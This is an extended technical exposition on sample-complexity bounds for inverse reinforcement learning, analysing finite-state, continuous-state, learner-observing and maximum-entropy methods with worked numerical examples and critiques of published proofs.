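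Near dependence is therefore a problem only when the expert's choice depends on the weak direction. This is rare in the original example, since (q, −q) is the best option only if the two weights nearly cancel. But the margin is a minimum over all states, so one difficult choice can determine it. An expert with weights (1, 0) might sometimes face all four options and take (1, 1), and at other times face only the two small options and take (q, −q). The learner then needs weights that explain both choices. The margin is 0.67 at q = 1 and 0.2 at q = 0.1, so near dependence multiplies 1/β² by 11. The second choice makes the record harder to fit, but it is also the only one that shows that the expert prefers the first feature.

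The program may return weights other than the true ones. If an expert with weights (1, 0) chooses (1, 1) from the full set of options, the program returns (½, ½), one of many weight vectors that make this choice optimal.

### How many transitions the learner needs

It remains to turn an error in the transition probabilities into an error in F. The inverse matrix in F is a sum of powers of P_{a₁}, discounted by powers of γ, and errors build up with each power. If every transition probability is within ε₁ of the truth, Komanduru and Honorio show that every entry of F is within

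2ε₁ · ((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²

of its true value. Here d is the largest number of states that any action can lead to from a single state, or in matrix terms the largest number of non-zero entries in a row. Setting this error to β/2 gives the sample bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program returns a correct reward from m samples if

m ≥ 64/(αβ²) · ( ((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)² )² · ln(4nk/δ).

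The preprint's abstract gives the sample complexity as order n² log(nk), while Komanduru and Honorio's abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings gives d² log(nk). Both abstracts omit the factor 1/β², which appears in the body of each paper. The preprint's version is the special case d = n, in which an action can lead to any state. The published bound is much smaller when an agent can move only to neighbouring states. With 1,000 states and at most three possible successors, for example, the factor falls from 1,000,000 to 9.

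Neither summary includes α. The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state in one step with probability at least α, an assumption that Metelli and colleagues call demanding. These n probabilities sum to at most 1, so α is at most 1/n and the factor 1/α is at least n. When d = n, the full bound therefore grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk)/β². The assumption is also hard to reconcile with a small d, because an action that can lead from the starting state to every state has n successors there. The two are compatible if each trajectory begins in a random state, as in Komanduru and Honorio's experiments, and α is the probability of the least likely starting state.

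They tested the program on thirty randomly generated environments with five states and five actions, and thirty with seven of each. The discount factor was 0.1 and the margin about 0.0032. A trial counted as a success if the learned reward satisfied all the inequalities under the true transition probabilities. The L1 program's success rate reached almost 100% with slightly more samples than the theory prescribes. Ng and Russell's linear program, multiplicative weights, Bayesian IRL and Gaussian-process IRL all succeeded much less often on the same estimates.

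This is a demanding test for the other methods. Multiplicative weights, for example, is designed only to match or beat the expert's performance. Ng and Russell's program is designed to find a reward that makes the expert optimal, but it maximizes the total of the estimated leads and requires only that each be zero or more. Its solution can therefore have a lead of zero in one state, offset by a large lead elsewhere, and a small sampling error then makes the reward wrong.

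The prescribed number in these plots is presumably the order n² log(nk)/β² without its constants, since the full bound would guarantee success before the mark, not after it. For seven states and seven actions, the order alone is 19 million samples, while the full bound, with α as large as possible and δ = 0.05, is 1.4 billion. If the discount factor were γ = 0.9 instead of the low value used here, the full bound would be about 105,000 times larger for the same margin.

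### The lower bound and the gap

A lower bound helps show how much of this large upper bound is necessary. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) derive one in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by constructing a family of problems that any algorithm has trouble telling apart. Each problem has n states and two actions. The expert's action leads to each state with probability 1/n, and the other action's probabilities deviate slightly from 1/n in a different way in each problem. A reward that makes the expert strictly optimal in one problem fails in all the others, so an algorithm that finds a suitable reward has also identified the problem.

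The proof then uses Fano's inequality, which bounds the chance of a correct identification by the amount of information in the data. Smaller deviations carry less information per transition, and they also reduce the margin. In the simplest version there are n problems, and any algorithm fails at least half the time if it has fewer than roughly

log n/(n²β²)

transitions, up to a constant. With the largest deviation that Komanduru and Honorio consider, β is about 1/√(2n³), and the bound becomes n log n, the figure in their abstract. So the n log n bound does not describe problems of growing size with a fixed margin. It is also small in absolute terms. For 100 states, the exact expression comes to 47 transitions, less than one for every two states.

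The factor 1/β² appears in both the upper and the lower bound, so in general no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the margin. The growth in the four-option example is therefore not just an artefact of a loose proof. The dependence on the number of states is much less settled. The orders in the two papers differ by a factor of about n⁴, or n⁵ if 1/α is included. In the experiment with seven states, the lower bound is about 370 transitions and the upper bound is 1.4 billion.

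Komanduru and Honorio reran that experiment to test the lower bound and added one with five states, five actions and a margin of about 0.0056. Every method succeeded in fewer than half the trials with sample sizes near or below the bound, and some improved only well above it. This is consistent with the theorem but does little to narrow the gap. Metelli and colleagues also note that the result concerns choosing a reward from a finite set, a more limited task than estimating all the rewards that fit.

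### Continuous states

With a continuous state, the number of inequalities is infinite and the transition probabilities no longer fit in a finite matrix. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) addresses both problems for a state s between −1 and 1 and a finite set of actions. The learner is again given the policy and can sample the next state from any state.

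They write the transition density under action a as a sum of products of basis functions,

P_a(s′ | s) = Σ Z_{ij} φ_i(s′) φ_j(s),

with a separate matrix Z for each action. The basis functions are orthonormal, which means that the integral of φ_iφ_j over the state space is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Suitably scaled sines and cosines are one example, and Legendre polynomials are another. The reward is a weighted sum of the same functions. This loses nothing, because if any reward makes the policy optimal, some reward of this form does too.

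To estimate Z, the learner draws starting states uniformly, samples a next state from each, and averages the products φ_i(s′)φ_j(s). Twice this average is an unbiased estimate of Z_{ij}, because orthonormality makes all the other terms integrate to zero. The learner keeps only the first k basis functions, so it has k² entries to estimate. The proof needs the total error in each row to be small, which means an error of at most ε/k in each entry. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

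m ≥ (8k²/ε²) · ln(2k²/δ)

samples for each action, or order k² log k for a fixed accuracy.

Assuming an orthonormal basis also removes the problem of poorly conditioned features. Suppose the functions were nearly linearly dependent, and let G be the matrix of the integrals of φ_iφ_j. The same average would then estimate GZG/2, and the learner would have to multiply by the inverse of G on both sides to get Z. Along the eigenvector of G with the smallest eigenvalue, this means dividing by that eigenvalue twice. With an orthonormal basis, G is the identity matrix, so no inversion is needed.

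The margin remains. Dexter and colleagues define it as before, except that the best weights of unit size must now give the expert's action a lead of at least β at every point of the interval. The learner cannot check every point, so it imposes the constraints on a grid in which every state is within a distance c of a grid point. If the lead changes at a rate of at most ρ, it can fall by at most cρ between grid points, which leaves an effective margin of β − cρ. A finer grid brings this close to β and costs computing time but no samples. The main theorem requires

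m ≥ 512 k² ln(2k²|A|/δ) / ( (β − cρ)² (½ − γΔ)⁴ ),

where |A| is the number of actions and Δ bounds the sum of absolute values in any row of Z. (A second condition, m ≥ 32k² ln(2k²|A|/δ), is weaker in practice.)

The choice of k also depends on the margin, because the part of Z that the learner discards must be small compared with β − cρ. A smaller margin therefore requires more basis functions. For sines and cosines and sufficiently smooth transitions, k must grow like 1/√β. This multiplies the 1/β² already in the bound by 1/β, giving order β⁻³ log(1/(βδ)). A margin ten times smaller then requires about 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times in the finite case.

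Two conditions restrict the theorem more than they might seem to. Dexter and colleagues observe that every problem with a strictly optimal policy has a positive margin, but strict optimality is a strong requirement in a continuous state space. For example, a driver might steer right when left of the lane's centre and left when right of it. If the transition densities vary continuously with the state, so does the difference in value between the two actions, which must be zero where the driver switches. The margin is then zero for every reward. In effect, the theorem covers only experts who take the same action everywhere.

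The other restriction comes from requiring γΔ to be less than ½. Because transition probabilities sum to 1, one entry of Z must equal 1 when the basis is orthonormal and includes a constant function. Δ is then at least 1, so γ must be below ½. The β⁻³ result requires Δ to be below 1/(4γ), so it needs γ below ¼.

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) does not require the expert's action to be strictly better than the alternatives. It works with costs instead of rewards, and it requires the cost function's coefficients to be nonnegative and add up to 1 to rule out the zero cost. It accepts any such cost function for which the optimality conditions hold to within ε. This definition allows the expert to be indifferent between two actions at some points, but the guarantee is weaker because the expert may be slightly suboptimal under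 the recovered cost.

Dexter and colleagues' experiments suggest that their algorithm works beyond the conditions of their theorem. They generated random polynomial transition functions with three actions, a discount factor of 0.7 and a margin of about 0.04. Δ was 1.45, so γΔ was about 1, twice the permitted limit. The logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the observed failure rate, still grew roughly in proportion to m/k², as the bound predicts. In a further experiment, the number of samples the algorithm needed depended strongly on the problem's margin.

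The method is harder to extend to states with many dimensions because the grid and the number of samples both grow exponentially with the dimension unless the transitions have special structure. Dexter and colleagues consider the case where the state splits into small groups of coordinates that evolve independently. The learner can then solve a separate problem for each group and add up the rewards, so the grid and the number of samples grow exponentially only with the size of the largest group.

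## Recovering weights from an agent that is still learning

An expert who always takes the same option reveals little about its weights. An agent that is still learning reveals more, because its changes in behaviour depend on how much it values every option, including those it will eventually stop taking. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use these changes to recover the weights. One of their examples is a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an experienced driver would avoid.

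### A linear equation for every update

Ramponi and colleagues assume that the agent's policy has d adjustable parameters θ and that the agent learns by policy gradient. It repeatedly moves θ in the direction in which its expected total reward rises fastest. That reward is w·μ(θ), so its gradient is J(θ)w. The matrix J, the Jacobian of the feature expectations, has a row for each policy parameter and a column for each of the k features. Its entries are the rates at which the feature expectations change with the parameters. With learning rate α_t, the agent's update at step t is

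Δ_t = θ_{t+1} − θ_t = α_t J_t w.

For an observer who knows Δ_t, α_t and J_t, these are d linear equations in k unknown weights. The observer can estimate J_t from the agent's trajectories and policy without knowing the transition probabilities. Standard policy-gradient estimators do this by multiplying the features along each trajectory by derivatives of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions.

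Estimation errors usually make the equations inconsistent, so the observer looks for the weights that minimize Σ‖Δ_t − α_t J_t w‖² over m updates. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

(Σ α_t² J_tᵀJ_t) w = Σ α_t J_tᵀΔ_t,

and therefore

ŵ = (Σ α_t² J_tᵀJ_t)⁻¹ (Σ α_t J_tᵀΔ_t).

The inverse exists unless some non-zero change in the weights would leave every update the same. (The paper's lemma requires the sum of the α_tJ_t to have full rank, which is more than necessary. Two Jacobians can cancel in the sum and still determine the weights together.)

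In the four-option example, let the policy parameters be the options' logits, so that the agent takes option i with probability proportional to exp(θ_i). Row i of the Jacobian is then option i's probability times the difference between its features and the average features. When the agent chooses uniformly, this row is a quarter of the option's features. With a learning rate of 1, an agent with weights (1, 0) and q = 0.1 changes its logits by (0.25, −0.25, 0.025, −0.025), a quarter of each option's reward. It follows from the first entry that the weights add up to 1, and from the third that they differ by 1. If the observer makes no errors, a single update therefore determines both weights exactly for any q above 0.

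### The bound for known policy parameters

Near dependence magnifies errors. In the example, JᵀJ is a quarter of the covariance matrix Σ, so its eigenvalues are 0.25 and 0.25q². Their square roots, 0.5 and 0.5q, are the singular values of J, the factors by which J stretches the strong and weak directions.

Ramponi and colleagues first analyse an observer who knows the policy parameters and learning rates but estimates each Jacobian from n trajectories. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with high probability,

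‖ŵ − w‖₂ ≤ O( (M/λ) · √(dk ln(2/δ)/(2n)) · ( √(ln(dk)/m) + √(dk) ) ).

Here M bounds the Jacobians, and λ > 0 is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Ψ̂ᵀΨ̂, where Ψ̂ is the matrix of all the estimated Jacobians stacked vertically. Ramponi and colleagues say that part of the error remains as the observer watches more updates. This is true only if λ refers to an average over the updates, which is how the proof they adapt scales its matrices. Without the averaging, the eigenvalue would grow roughly in proportion to m, and the whole bound would vanish as the observer watches more updates.

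For one update at uniform choice, reducing q from 1 to 0.1 reduces λ from 0.25 to 0.0025 and makes the bound 100 times larger. The error shrinks like 1/√n, so the observer would need 10,000 times as many trajectories to compensate.

### Inverse eigenvalues and inverse singular values

This is too pessimistic. Suppose the observer knows J exactly but measures the update with an error e. Then

ŵ − w = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀe.

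In the weak direction, Jᵀ multiplies the error by 0.5q and the inverse divides it by 0.25q². Together they multiply the error by 2/q, the inverse of the smallest singular value. The proof of Theorem 4.1 instead bounds the two steps separately, using the largest singular value, 0.5, for Jᵀ and the smallest eigenvalue, 0.25q², for the inverse, which gives 2/q². No error can reach both bounds at once when q is below 1.

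| Measurement error of length 0.01 | q = 1 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible error in the weights | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Bound with the inverse eigenvalue | 0.02 | 2 |

Errors in the Jacobian are harder to analyse because they change the matrix that the observer inverts. The standard tool is a 1973 theorem by Wedin, which Epperly (2023), in *Fast and Forward Stable Randomized Algorithms for Linear Least-Squares Problems*, gives in a simple form. Let x minimize ‖b − Ax‖, and let r = b − Ax be the residual, the part of b that no x can explain. If relative errors of at most ε in A and b change the solution to x̂, then

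‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2.23 κ ( ‖x‖ + κ‖r‖/‖A‖ ) ε,

provided that εκ is at most 0.1. Here κ is the largest singular value of A divided by the smallest. For the Jacobian in the example, κ is 1/q, the square root of the condition number of Σ.

When the residual is zero, only the first term remains, and the error is proportional to the inverse of the smallest singular value. A large residual adds a dependence on κ², and hence on the inverse eigenvalue. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) credits this distinction to an earlier analysis by Golub and Wilkinson. In a similar bound from Ipsen's *Solution of Least Squares Problems with Randomized Preconditioned Normal Equations* (2025), the second term is the larger one when ‖r‖/(‖A‖‖x‖) exceeds about 1/κ. For weights (1, 0) and q = 0.1, this happens when the residual is longer than 0.05, or about a seventh of the length of the update.

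If an agent follows its gradient exactly, its update is J times the true weights, so there is no residual. Under the paper's assumptions, the inverse singular value therefore describes the error better than the inverse eigenvalue does. The inverse eigenvalue becomes relevant if the agent's updates also include changes that no weights could produce, such as raising the logits of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) together.

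Solving the closed form directly on a computer also squares κ, as Daužickaitė, Freitag and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the role of reorthogonalisation in LSQR*, but this affects only rounding errors. According to Ipsen, such a calculation breaks down in double precision when κ is about 10⁷, whereas κ is 10 in the example.

### A bias that more updates do not remove

One part of the error involves the inverse eigenvalue even without a residual. Noise in the estimated Jacobians averages to zero, but its square has a positive average. This makes the matrix that the observer inverts too large, which shrinks the estimated weights.

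Suppose the noise adds 0.0025 to JᵀJ in every direction of the weights. At q = 1, both eigenvalues rise from 0.25 to 0.2525, and an agent with weights (1, 0) appears to have weights (0.99, 0). At q = 0.1, the smaller eigenvalue doubles from 0.0025 to 0.005, which halves the estimate's component along that eigenvector. The observer then finds weights of about (0.75, 0.25), no matter how many such updates it sees. More trajectories for each policy would reduce this error by reducing the noise.

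Theorem 4.1 adapts a result from McWilliams, Krummenacher and colleagues (*Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models*, 2014), who found the same kind of bias in ordinary regression with noisy inputs. They point out that unbiased estimation is possible if the noise covariance is known. An observer of a learning agent could estimate this covariance from the variation between trajectories, although Ramponi and colleagues do not try this.

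The bias is proportional to the variance of the noise, which shrinks like 1/n. The proof of Theorem 4.1 contains this faster rate, but its last step weakens it to 1/√n. With the faster rate, the bias is proportional to 1/(λn) and the random part of the error to 1/√(λn), so when λ falls by a factor of 100, it takes 100 times as many trajectories to keep either one the same size. The factor of 10,000 therefore comes from the last step of the proof rather than from the problem itself.

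Even the factor of 100 assumes equal noise in every direction. If the observer knows the options' features and estimates the Jacobian from the agent's choices, the noise in the weak direction shrinks with q, and the bias in this example does not get worse.

### When the observer sees only behaviour

An observer rarely has access to the agent's policy parameters. Ramponi and colleagues' full algorithm, LOGEL, first estimates these parameters by behavioural cloning, separately for each stage of learning. It then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the weights until both converge. The learning rates and weights enter the update only as the product α_t w, so doubling every learning rate and halving the weights gives the same fit. The observer therefore cannot recover the scale of the weights without knowing the learning rates.

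Theorem 5.1 covers a single update with a learning rate of 1. The agent's actions follow a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of state features, and θ contains the weights in this sum. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖₂ ≤ O( (M + M_S²M_R)/σ_min(J) · √(ln(2/δ)/(nη)) ),

where M_S and M_R bound the state features and the reward features, and σ_min(J) is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian. The proof applies Wedin's theorem with no residual, so this bound has the better rate. In the four-option example, reducing q from 1 to 0.1 makes the factor 1/σ_min(J) 10 times larger, which 100 times as many trajectories can offset.

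The other new quantity, η, measures the conditioning of the state features. The theorem defines it as a lower bound on the smallest singular value of SᵀS, where the n rows of S are the features of the observed states. This cannot be right, because SᵀS isn't divided by n. If the only state feature is always 1, then SᵀS = n and the bound would shrink like 1/n, but the average of n noisy actions has an error of order 1/√n. The appendix quotes a regression theorem that does divide the matrix by n, but the lemma that applies it omits the division and keeps the n in the bound. The source of the regression theorem, the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), also uses the smallest eigenvalue of the divided matrix. The bound makes sense if η refers to SᵀS/n.

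The bound can therefore be large because of either the features the agent responds to or its reward features. A robot with two sensors that give almost the same reading has a small η even if its reward features are independent, because an observer cannot tell which sensor the robot responds to. Nearly dependent reward features make σ_min(J) small even if the observer can estimate the policy well. If the smallest eigenvalues of SᵀS/n and JᵀJ both fall by a factor of 100, the bound becomes 100 times larger.

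The O-notation omits some large factors. One is T/(1−γ), where T is the trajectory length. It equals 500 in one of the paper's experiments, where T = 20 and γ = 0.96. The theorem also requires the error in the estimated Jacobian to be smaller than σ_min(J), which is 0.5 at q = 1 and 0.05 at q = 0.1.

In the four-option example, estimating the policy takes many observations. At q = 0.1, the first update from uniform choice changes the difference between the logits of the two small options by only 0.05. For this change to reach two standard errors, the observer needs about 25,600 choices from the agent before the update and as many after it. At q = 1, the observer needs about 256 before and 256 after. After this update, the agent chooses like a soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 4, so the observer can still infer little about its reward from its behaviour.

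Waiting for the agent to finish learning does not help this method, because the updates become less informative. Once the agent takes (1, 1) 97% of the time and each other option 1% of the time, the smaller singular value of J has fallen from 0.5q to 0.02q. Once learning converges to a point where the gradient is zero, Jw = 0 holds for the true weights and every multiple of them. Qu, He and colleagues (2023) study such converged experts in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* and have to fix the scale themselves, by requiring nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

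### Experiments

Ramponi and colleagues' first experiment uses a gridworld with five regions, one feature for each region, and true weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer knows the policy parameters. In one test, it sees one update and 5 to 50 trajectories. In another, it sees 2 to 10 updates with only 5 trajectories for each policy. Over 20 runs, more trajectories or more updates brought the normalized weights close to the true ones, and the bias had no visible effect.

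No two features are ever active together, so if the five regions cover the whole grid, exactly one feature equals 1 at every step, and the five feature expectations have the same sum under every policy. The columns of the true Jacobian then add up to zero, so its smallest singular value is 0, and the estimated Jacobian has a positive λ only because of sampling noise. The zero singular value matters little here, because adding a constant to all five weights does not change the agent's behaviour, and the true weights average only −0.4.

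In a second gridworld experiment, LOGEL also had to estimate the policies. It recovered the weights of four different learners, including one that used Q-learning, which does not follow a policy gradient. An earlier method, Learning from a Learner (LfL), assumes the agent's policy improves in a particular way at every step. LfL failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL on two of the others.

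The MuJoCo experiments use two simulated robots, a one-legged Hopper and an arm called Reacher. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method, with 16 running in parallel and 2,000 steps per trajectory. The observers used learning steps 10 to 20 because the earlier ones were too noisy. Ramponi and colleagues then trained new agents on the recovered rewards and scored them under the true reward, on a scale where 0 is the original agent's first policy and 1 is its last observed one. Over 10 runs, LOGEL's reward worked well for both robots, though learning was slower for Reacher. LfL's reward failed for Hopper.

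None of these experiments varies how dependent the features are. Reacher comes closest to a test, because 26 of its features are radial basis functions centred on different distances from the goal, and neighbouring functions may overlap. But the paper does not report the singular values for this case, and it scores performance instead of the weights, which can hide large weight errors in directions with small singular values.

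A preliminary driving experiment reports weights for time, jerk, harsh braking and crashes. The true normalized weights are 0.0017, 0.0003, 0 and 0.9980, and LOGEL recovered 0.0401, 0.0174, 0 and 0.9424. Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets quite similar, but a crash is as bad as about 590 time steps of delay under the true weights and only about 24 under the recovered ones.

### The gradient assumption

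The accuracy of the recovered weights depends on how accurate the assumed learning rule is. Suppose the agent in the four-option example adjusts the logits of the two small options twice as fast as the observer thinks. An agent with weights (1, 0) then appears to have weights (1.5, −0.5), so the observer concludes that it dislikes a feature to which it is indifferent. This happens at every q, and the equations still fit perfectly, so the fit does not reveal the error. Near dependence magnifies other departures from the gradient by up to 2/q, as it does measurement errors, but collecting more trajectories does not remove these departures.

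Ramponi and colleagues defend the assumption by citing the success of gradient-based algorithms, the close links between policy gradients and methods such as Q-learning, and some evidence that people learn in a similar way. Their results with Q-learning suggest that the update need not be exact. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) also reports good results in most of its tests from treating the demonstrator as a learner, even with the wrong parameters for the learning algorithm. Treating a learner as an agent with a fixed policy made the results worse.

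Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, keep the gradient assumption and also require a small, known learning rate. Their observer pools trajectories from consecutive policies and fits one policy to each pool. Larger pools reduce sampling noise but mix policies that differ more. Because good features are hard to choose, they represent the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. This removes the feature weights and the condition on the reward features, but their error bound covers only the fitted policies, not the reward.

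## Maximum-likelihood estimation from noisy experts

An observer who misses the learning phase can still recover the weights if the expert keeps making mistakes and the mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The observer then needs a model of how often each mistake occurs. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a popular one in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### The maximum-entropy expert

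In this model, the expert picks a trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w),

where φ(ξ) is the trajectory's feature return and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ′)) over every trajectory ξ′ available from the same starting state. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The soft-optimal expert in the four-option example, with its temperature of 1, is a special case.

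Ziebart and colleagues derived this formula from feature matching. Many distributions over trajectories have the same feature expectation as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most random one, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the features. That distribution has the exponential form above.

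The model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories rather than to single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A maximum-entropy driver takes each route a third of the time. A driver who chose at each junction according to the best return available after each turn would take the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

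When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies exp(w·φ(ξ)) by the transition probabilities along the trajectory. According to *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this selects the distribution that agrees best with the environment's dynamics among those that match the features. But the approximation overestimates the probability of good outcomes. If the only available action leads to a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the model gives the return of 1 a probability of 73%.

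### The likelihood and its curvature

Suppose an observer has n demonstrations that start in the same state, with average feature return φ̂. The average negative log-likelihood of the weights is

ℓ(w) = ln Z(w) − w·φ̂.

Its first derivative is the feature expectation under the model minus φ̂. The maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ makes the two equal, so the resulting policy also has the performance guarantee of feature matching.

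Only ln Z(w) contributes to the second derivative of the loss, because the other term is linear in w. The first derivative of ln Z(w) is the mean of the feature returns under the model, and the second is their covariance matrix, which is therefore the curvature matrix of the loss. If the feature returns hardly vary in some direction, the loss is nearly flat in that direction, and a small error in φ̂ changes the estimate a lot.

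In the four-option example with q = 0.1, an observer who knows the exact feature expectation of an expert with weights (1, 0) recovers those weights, whereas the max-margin algorithm stopped at (0.707, −0.707). But the estimate depends on a small difference between the averages of the two features, which is 0.008 under weights (1, 0) and zero under weights (0.5, 0.5). With 1,000 choices, the standard error of this difference is 0.004.

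For large samples, classical theory gives the covariance of the errors in ŵ as the inverse of the curvature matrix, divided by n. After 1,000 choices by this expert, the standard error of the first weight is about 0.05 at q = 1 and 0.25 at q = 0.1.

### A bound for finite samples

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, mainly study how to learn a reward from people's rankings of alternatives. A maximum-entropy expert's choice resembles a ranking that reveals only the first place, so their methods carry over to IRL. They present the result, their Lemma 6.1, as the first sample-complexity bound for maximum-entropy IRL. (Ziebart and colleagues had already noted that Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the feature expectations, but this does not bound the error in the weights.)

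The lemma assumes deterministic transitions and true weights of length at most B that sum to zero. The observer maximizes the likelihood over weights that meet the same conditions. Let |T| be the largest number of trajectories available from any starting state, and let L be the largest possible length of a feature return. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖_{D+λI} ≤ C · √( |T|²(k + ln(1/δ))/(g²n) + λB² ), with g = e^(−4LB)/2.

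Here k is the number of features, C is an unspecified constant, I is the identity matrix and λ is any positive number. The matrix D is the average of (φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′))(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′))ᵀ over all pairs of trajectories from the same starting state. With one starting state, D is twice the covariance matrix for an expert who picks uniformly at random, so in the four-option example the eigenvalues of D are 2 and 2q².

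### Where the factors come from

The proof first bounds the curvature of the loss from below. The curvature matrix is half the sum of P(ξ)P(ξ′)(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′))(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′))ᵀ over all pairs of trajectories. Because every return lies between −LB and LB, every trajectory has a probability of at least e^(−2LB)/|T|. The curvature is therefore at least gD in every direction, for any allowed weights.

The range of rewards matters here, and the exponential dependence on it is partly real. An expert with weights (3, 3) takes option (1, 1) more than 99% of the time. Even at q = 1, the curvature along (1, −1)/√2 is about 0.01 for this expert, compared with 1 for an expert who picks uniformly.

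Zhu and colleagues define L as a bound on the features of a single step, but their proof applies it to the return of a whole trajectory. Under the per-step definition, the exponent in g needs an extra factor for the number of steps, which their lemma on comparing two trajectories includes. For ten steps and LB = 1 per step, 1/g² is about 2 × 10³⁵.

The other part of the proof bounds the slope of the loss at the true weights, which is zero except for sampling error. Zhu and colleagues write this slope as a sum over pairs of trajectories and apply a bound based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with a row for every pair. This is where |T|² comes from. (The printed proof then bounds the squared length of a vector by a multiple of k + ln(1/δ), although that length grows with n. The lemma survives, because the matrix has at most k non-zero eigenvalues, and using this fact gives the stated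 bound.)

The trajectory count makes the bound very loose. If each of the four options appeared twice in the list, the expert's choices would carry the same information about the weights and D would not change, but |T|² would be four times larger. With four actions per step and 20 steps, |T| can be 4²⁰, or about 10¹², and |T|² about 10²⁴. Computation time does not grow in the same way, because Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards and then forwards through the states without listing the trajectories.

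A more direct calculation removes the dependence on the trajectory count |T|. With one starting state, no trajectory has a probability above e^(2LB)/|T|, so the curvature matrix is at most e^(4LB)D/2 in every direction. The expected squared slope, measured in the norm that the proof uses, is then at most k·e^(4LB)/(2n). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the count can be much larger than k and suggest splitting each choice into pairwise comparisons to reduce it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since proved a sharper bound without the count.

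The weights (0.5, −0.5), for example, satisfy the lemma's conditions with B = 0.71 and LB = 1. For a weighted error of 0.1 with 95% probability, the lemma requires about 95 million choices, even if C is 1 and λ is negligible. The classical approximation gives a typical weighted error of 0.1 after about 250 choices at q = 1 and 200 at q = 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues get a similar bound when the expert chooses noisily between actions instead of trajectories, with the number of actions in place of |T|. However, this version assumes that each action's long-run value is linear in the features, and it recovers the weights of that value rather than of the reward.

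### From the weighted norm to the weights

The weighted error hardly depends on q, but the ordinary length of the error does. To bound it, the observer has to divide by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of D:

‖ŵ − w‖₂ ≤ ‖ŵ − w‖_D / √λ_min(D).

In the example, this means multiplying by 1/√(2q²), which is 0.71 at q = 1 and 7.1 at q = 0.1. A weighted error of 0.1 therefore allows an error of length up to 0.071 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, where the error is as large as the true weight vector (0.5, −0.5). Reducing the second error to the size of the first takes 100 times as many choices. The classical approximation gives a similar increase, from about 130 choices to 10,000 for a typical error of length 0.1.

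Requiring the weights to sum to zero makes sense when each option has its own feature, since adding the same number to every weight then changes nothing. In the four-option example, the requirement excludes the strong direction, which is easy to learn, and leaves only the weak one. Weights (1, 0) do not satisfy it. The proof of the lemma never uses this condition, so one can drop it. The factor is then still 0.71 for errors in the strong direction, whatever q is.

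Ziebart and colleagues' application has exactly dependent features. They fitted the model to about 1,850 taxi trips around Pittsburgh, using 22 route features that include the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level, and on roads with each number of lanes. If every road segment has one road type and one speed level, the miles by road type and the miles by speed both add up to the length of the route. Raising the cost per mile of every road type by some amount and lowering the cost per mile of every speed level by the same amount therefore leaves every route's total cost unchanged. The smallest eigenvalue is zero, and the cost the model assigns to a mile of interstate is partly arbitrary.

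This does not affect predictions. On trips not in the training data, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route.

### What λ can and cannot do

The λ in the lemma looks like the penalty in ridge regression, which stabilizes estimates when features are nearly dependent. But the estimator does not contain λ. The observer computes the same ŵ whatever λ is, and only the norm in the bound changes. (An actual penalty on the weights changes the estimate, and its effects are different.)

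A larger λ also cannot produce a useful bound on the weak direction. Write a for |T|²(k + ln(1/δ))/(g²n). The lemma's bound on the squared length of the error in the weak direction is then

C² · (a + λB²)/(2q² + λ).

For any λ, this lies between C²a/(2q²), the bound without λ, and C²B². The proof needs C to be at least 2, so C²B² is at least 4B², the largest possible squared distance between two weight vectors of length at most B. Increasing λ therefore only moves the bound from one that depends on the data towards one that holds without any data.

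The parameter λ keeps the formula valid when D has an eigenvalue of zero. Zhu and colleagues note that λ can be 0 if D is invertible, which holds in the example for any q above 0.

### Acting on a pessimistic estimate

When a learner needs the weights only to choose a good policy, Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism. For each policy, the learner finds the lowest reward under any weights within the lemma's error bound ε_n of the estimate, and it then picks the policy for which this lowest reward is highest. In effect, it subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated reward, and the penalty is larger for policies whose features the data cover poorly.

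Their Theorem 6.2 bounds how far this policy falls short of the optimal policy π* for the true reward. Apart from a constant, the shortfall is at most

ε_n · ‖(D + λI)^(−1/2)(μ(π*) − v)‖₂,

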